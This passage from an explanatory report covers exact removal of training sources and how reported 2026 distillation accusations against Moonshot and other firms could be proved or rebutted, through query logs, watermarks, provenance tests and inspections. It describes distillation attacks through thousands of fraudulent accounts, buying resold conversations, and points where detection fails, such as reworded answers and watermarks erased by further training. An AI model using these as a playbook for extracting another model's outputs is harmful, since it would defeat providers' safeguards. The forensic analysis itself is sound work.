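Here $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights, $G$ for the set of sources in use, $\Delta\theta_g$ for the add-on trained on source $g$, and $w_g(c)$ for how strongly that add-on counts for this prompt. To remove a source, the developer drops its add-on and recalculates the weights $w_g$. The result is exact under three conditions:

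1. **Shared settings stay fixed.** The base model and all other common settings are the same whichever sources the developer includes.
2. **Each add-on comes from its own source alone.** No other source's data influences it.
3. **Generation uses only the included sources.** The rule that combines the add-ons can't draw on anything derived from a removed source.

Under these conditions, removing a source leaves the same model the developer would have built without it. A program that chooses among the add-ons would break the third condition if it were trained on all the sources, because the removed source would still influence it. Murata and colleagues checked 72 removals for each of seven ways of combining the add-ons, and every result was bit-for-bit identical to a model assembled without the removed source.

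Because removing a source takes little compute, the developer can also test removing sources in combination. When two sources contained nearly the same character, the model could still draw it until both were removed. Testing pairs this way would reveal the influence of two copies of a manual, which removing only one copy could miss.

The guarantee doesn't cover the base model's own training data or any model trained on all its sources together, so the chemistry company couldn't apply it to its existing model. Murata and colleagues tested the guarantee only on images, with a few artificial sources.

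### What the company can claim afterwards

The table shows what can be claimed about the resulting model after using each method, assuming the company found every copy of the manual and everything derived from it.

| Method | Non-membership | No effect | No dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, or SISA with every affected shard retrained | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay with zero weight | Only for the replayed training | Only if the starting weights are clean | Only if the starting weights are clean |
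| Sony's composition | Only for the add-ons | Only if the base model is clean | Only if the base model is clean |
| Separate neurons for each source | No | Approximately | Good evidence for the facts tested |
| Approximate unlearning | No | No, though a certificate can limit the effect | Some evidence for the capability tested, until someone trains the model further |

Even exact removal doesn't put the company in the position of a rival that never had the manual, since the manual must have been in the training data to be deleted. Abdullah X's log keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, so it could show which steps used the manual. In a copyright case, such a record would establish access and probably copying, since the copying happened before the deletion. The old model may also have written practice questions or graded answers for newer models, and those models would need cleaning too.

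In the clean-room analogy, retraining without the manual is like replacing a programmer who has read IBM's code with one who hasn't, while approximate unlearning is like asking the first programmer to forget it. Either way, the company has to admit that somebody on the project had the code.

A company may also receive a deletion request for a document it never had. It should then record how it searched for the document and that it found nothing to delete. If it wrote only that it had "unlearned" the document, the requester's lawyers could present that entry as an admission that the company once had it.

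## How could a developer answer a charge of distillation?

The firm's manual is one document, and an expert with a copy can search a dataset for it. A rival model's outputs are harder to search for, because there are billions of them and the copies are held by the rival and its customers. Customers also post many of them online, where any developer may collect them unintentionally. In the American and Chinese disputes of 2026, the accusers described evidence that the accused companies had sent questions to their models. That is easier to show than that a particular model was trained on the answers.

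### The accusations of 2026

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of taking American technology through distillation. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported his claim that the company had targeted Claude Fable 5. Researchers called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and complained that officials had not backed them up. According to Shen, they also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The lack of copyright may affect whether Moonshot broke any law, but it has no bearing on whether the company used Fable.

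Moonshot had already denied a similar rumor on July 21, when its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, told reporters that Kimi K3's progress came from an original architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of existing ones. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized Moonshot for releasing K3's weights, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Both statements are about *no dependence*. A better architecture helps a model learn more from its data, but it doesn't show what the data was.

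Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, jokingly replied to Kratsios's post that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. In fact, Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9 and K3 came out on July 17, more than five weeks later. That is probably still too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. But a company can add a rival's answers in the last weeks of training, when it teaches a nearly finished model to reason or write code. Xian's argument is therefore evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, but it does little to rebut the claim that the training data included some of Fable's answers.

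The Chinese government also rejected the charge, insisting that the country's AI companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the advisory named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

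Two days later Anthropic made a slightly different charge against Moonshot, which 林 (2026) summarizes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Anthropic said that over ten days Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. Most of the requests went to Claude's Opus models, so even if Anthropic is right, this is weak support for Kratsios's charge about Fable.

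The October reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have the least supporting evidence. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes allegations that the two companies trained newer models on Astra's outputs. According to the article, the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and statements by American AI providers, and no public technical evidence confirms them.

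Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). They concluded that Chinese organizations use the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. Because this evidence comes from the Chinese side, it is harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint. It makes any single accusation more plausible, much as evidence of access does in a copyright case, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot trained K3 this way.

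### What account and query logs can show

The company that runs the rival model has records of who queried it and what they asked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic linked accounts to companies through IP addresses, payment methods, timing and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that people at those companies used Claude. But Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused.

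Attribution can go wrong when several customers share an intermediary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, but says some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Correctly tracing the exchanges to a company doesn't show what the company did with the answers. AI companies test their rivals' models to compare them with their own, and their engineers may use those models to write code. Putting 10,000 test questions to Claude ten times each produces 100,000 exchanges, not far below DeepSeek's total. Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Developers use models this way when they train by reinforcement learning, but also in ordinary evaluations. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours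 of its release, but a company that only wanted to compare products might have done the same.

High volume makes these explanations less convincing. It is hard to think of an evaluation that needs 13 million exchanges, let alone 151 million. Logs can also contain more direct evidence if a company uses the rival's model to help with the training itself. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure. If an engineer pasted in a program that turns Claude's answers into training examples, the logs would document the distillation. Publishing an excerpt like that would support an accusation better than publishing another count of exchanges.

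### Names, phrases and watermarks

Other evidence comes from the suspect model's behavior, most strikingly when it calls itself by its rival's name. If K3 answered "I am Claude," there would be at least two explanations other than distillation, though many people would take the answer as proof of distillation.

One possible explanation is that Claude itself wrote the reply. If Moonshot passes some customers' requests to Claude, the replies to those requests are not evidence about K3's training. A tester can rule this out by running K3's downloaded weights on a separate computer.

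The other explanation, which DeepSeek gave for the OpenAI answers in its data, is that the web contains a lot of text written by AI models, including chats in which they identify themselves. People also publish AI-written text without labeling it. Claude wrote most of the new version of chardet, and any company that trains on public code may have that code in its dataset without ever having queried Claude.

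A model giving the wrong name is weaker evidence of distillation if undistilled models often do the same. A tester could ask the same question of models with public training data, after checking that their developers didn't deliberately train them on Claude's answers. If a third of those models sometimes claim to be Claude, the same claim from K3 is weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude.

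Shared phrasing is also weak evidence of distillation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one built from it. Someone relying on a general similarity score could therefore accuse the wrong developer.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying, for the reason Judge Cudahy gave in the Bee Gees' case, but two models can learn the same false date from the same web page. The accused developer can look for the mistake in models finished before the rival's model existed. If a model from 2025 makes the same odd error as Fable and K3, K3 probably did not get it from Fable.

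A watermark is better evidence because the accuser chooses it at random. In earlier experiments, such a mark was detectable when it covered 5% of the training text. If Moonshot had collected all 3.4 million exchanges, at about 1,000 tokens each, it would have 3.4 billion tokens. They would make up 0.02% of a dataset as large as DeepSeek-V3's, far too little to detect. But they would make up 34% of a 10-billion-token dataset used for the last stage of training, and there the mark might well be detectable.

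The innocent explanation is again that K3 may have picked up the watermark from answers customers posted on the web. The accuser can largely rule this out by using a separate secret key to watermark the answers it gives the suspect accounts. Public text would then carry a different mark, so a trace of the special key in K3 would connect those accounts with K3's training data. The accuser could test K3 for that key and for 9,999 unused ones. If K3 had not learned from the specially marked answers, the real key would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring highest.

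Even this wouldn't prove that Moonshot sent the requests, since somebody else could have collected the answers and sold them to Moonshot. A missing watermark proves less, because further training often removes watermarks.

### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Statisticians have developed more formal tests of whether two models are related, mostly to catch someone who takes a model's weights, trains them a little further and presents the result as new. Distillation is a different charge, because the student can start from its own random weights and receive only the teacher's answers.

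Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare weights directly. The artificial neurons in a layer of a model can change places, along with their connections, without affecting any answer. Which neuron ends up in which place depends on the random starting weights. If two models started independently, neuron 5 in one has no more in common with neuron 5 in the other than with neuron 900. The tester measures how similar the neurons in matching places are, then shuffles one model's neurons $m$ times and measures again. If $k$ of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original, the p-value is

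$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A second test matches neurons by how they respond to text before comparing the models, so rearranging the neurons doesn't hide a copy.

This test works regardless of what data the two models trained on, so it can help detect copied weights but not distillation. A model trained from scratch only on Claude's answers would correctly pass as independent, because its weights were not copied. The test also requires both models' weights, and Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret.

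*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* needs only the suspect model's answers. A palimpsest is a parchment on which someone has written over an older, erased text that remains faintly visible. Language models resemble one in that they remember recent training examples best, while older ones fade without quite disappearing. Suppose the owner of a model shuffled the training data before using it. The owner then asks whether the suspect model finds the later examples easier to predict:

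$$\phi = \rho\left(\log \frac{p_B(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example and $t_i$ is its place in the order. The suspect model gives the example probability $p_B$. An unrelated model gives it probability $p_0$, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. The rank correlation is $\rho$.

The great advantage of this test is that shared web data can't explain a positive result. Two developers may well have trained on the same web pages, but the order in which one of them shuffled those pages isn't on the web. If the suspect model is independent, the correlation should be zero apart from chance.

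The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 10,000 examples, chance produces correlations of around 0.01. With a million, chance produces only around 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is overwhelming evidence. The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had made by training Pythia and OLMo models further. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million.

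The same paper also reports what looks like a mistake in a developer's documentation. The developer describes one Pythia model, popular among researchers, as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the model's answers followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. Nobody had any reason to lie about this, so even an honest statement about training data can be wrong.

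All these models started from the original's weights. A student trained only on the original's answers might still show a faint trace, because a teacher more often repeats phrases it learned late. These experiments don't show whether the test would detect that trace. A pass would therefore be good evidence that Moonshot did not start from a rival's weights, but little evidence that it did not train on a rival's answers.

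A third test, from the same paper, checks whether a given model wrote a piece of text. The model's owner goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. If the text is noticeably more probable under the original model than under these retrained copies, the original probably wrote it. With two retrained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the test gave a median p-value of 0.0014 on 640 tokens of text, although the results varied a lot.

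This is the test most relevant to distillation, because an inspector could apply it to documents in the accused company's dataset. It would show whether Claude wrote them, even if Anthropic no longer had the original exchange, but not whether Moonshot had asked Claude for them or found them online. The experiments also used models trained only to continue text, not finished products like Claude.

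| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | Does it detect training on outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing neurons | Both models' weights | The models share starting weights | No |
| Order of training data, by questioning the model | The rival's training order and the suspect model's answers | The suspect model comes from the rival's weights | Unknown |
| Order of training data, from text | The rival's training order, a late checkpoint, and some text | The rival's model wrote the text | Yes, if the tester can read the suspect's training data |

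### What the accused could show

A court would usually leave the burden of proof with the accuser, so an accused developer may decide to say nothing. If it wants to convince customers or a regulator, most of its options require it to reveal something it would rather keep private.

The easiest way is with a dated commitment to the model's weights. If Moonshot had published a hash of a nearly finished K3 before June 9, it could now prove that this version learned nothing from Fable's public release, and the hash would have revealed nothing about the model. Moonshot would then have to account only for the training after that date. But a company has to publish the hash before anyone accuses it, and a hash that predates Fable's release wouldn't answer charges about older Claude models.

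Next, the company keeps *provenance records* for its synthetic data, listing which model wrote each document, when, from what prompt and with what random seed. An inspector then picks documents at random and has the company generate them again. On the same hardware and software, the text should match exactly. As with replayed training steps, a sample of 300 would probably expose false origins if 1% of the documents had them, but not if only 0.01% did.

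The records also have to cover the model that wrote the documents. If that model had itself trained on Claude's answers, it could pass on what it learned, perhaps even through text that seems unrelated, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. These records would reveal valuable secrets, because the prompts and the choice of models are a large part of how a company makes its product good. The developer would presumably show them to an independent inspector rather than the accuser.

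A company can also truthfully say that it never sent Claude a question and still have trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic alleged in its September report that some companies buy records of other people's conversations with American models from resellers. A *vendor audit* checks where purchased data came from by comparing contracts, invoices and sample files. It is weaker evidence than the company's own records because a supplier may not know the data's origin either, as with the AI-generated images in Adobe's library. A freelancer paid to write answers by hand can also secretly use a chatbot. The audit would reveal the company's suppliers and prices, and probably which abilities it was paying to improve.

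A *confidential inspection* would be the most informative, because it combines the accuser's logs with the accused's training data. Each side gives its material to an expert whom both accept. The expert takes 100,000 answers that Claude gave to the suspect accounts and 100,000 that it gave to ordinary customers, and searches the dataset for both. If about 30 from each group appear, people posting Claude's answers online could explain the matches. If 40,000 from the suspect accounts appear and only 30 from ordinary customers, the suspect accounts were a source of training data.

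The comparison with ordinary customers matters because any large dataset will contain some of Claude's writing, so a count of matches alone could make an innocent company look guilty. The search can still miss answers that the company reworded, as well as Claude's work as a grader, which may leave only a number in the data or affect only which answers the company kept. The expert also needs a training transcript, or some other proof that the company trained on the dataset it handed over.

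Moonshot would have to open its dataset to the expert, and Anthropic would have to hand over customers' conversations and perhaps clues to how it identifies suspicious accounts. They could reveal less by exchanging hashes of short runs of words, so that the expert sees only how many match. It may be harder to find an expert whom an American company, a Chinese company and both their governments would trust.

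Finally, the company could rerun part of the training without the suspect data. If that data entered only in the last stage, the company can start from the checkpoint before it, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. If the new model does about as well on coding and reasoning tests, that is good evidence that the original did not depend on the data, but not that the data was absent from its training. To remove the rival's answers, the company would have to identify them, and so admit that it had them.

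A developer can retrain the model without any document whose origin it can't prove. If the new model does well, its abilities don't depend on any of the rival's answers that might be in those documents. A poor result would be hard to interpret, because the developer would also have removed a lot of data that didn't come from the rival.

Other laboratories could instead repeat Moonshot's work, though the evidence would have the same limits as the replications of DeepSeek's R1. Moonshot would have to publish enough of its method for competitors to copy it, and those laboratories would have to keep Claude's answers out of their own training data.
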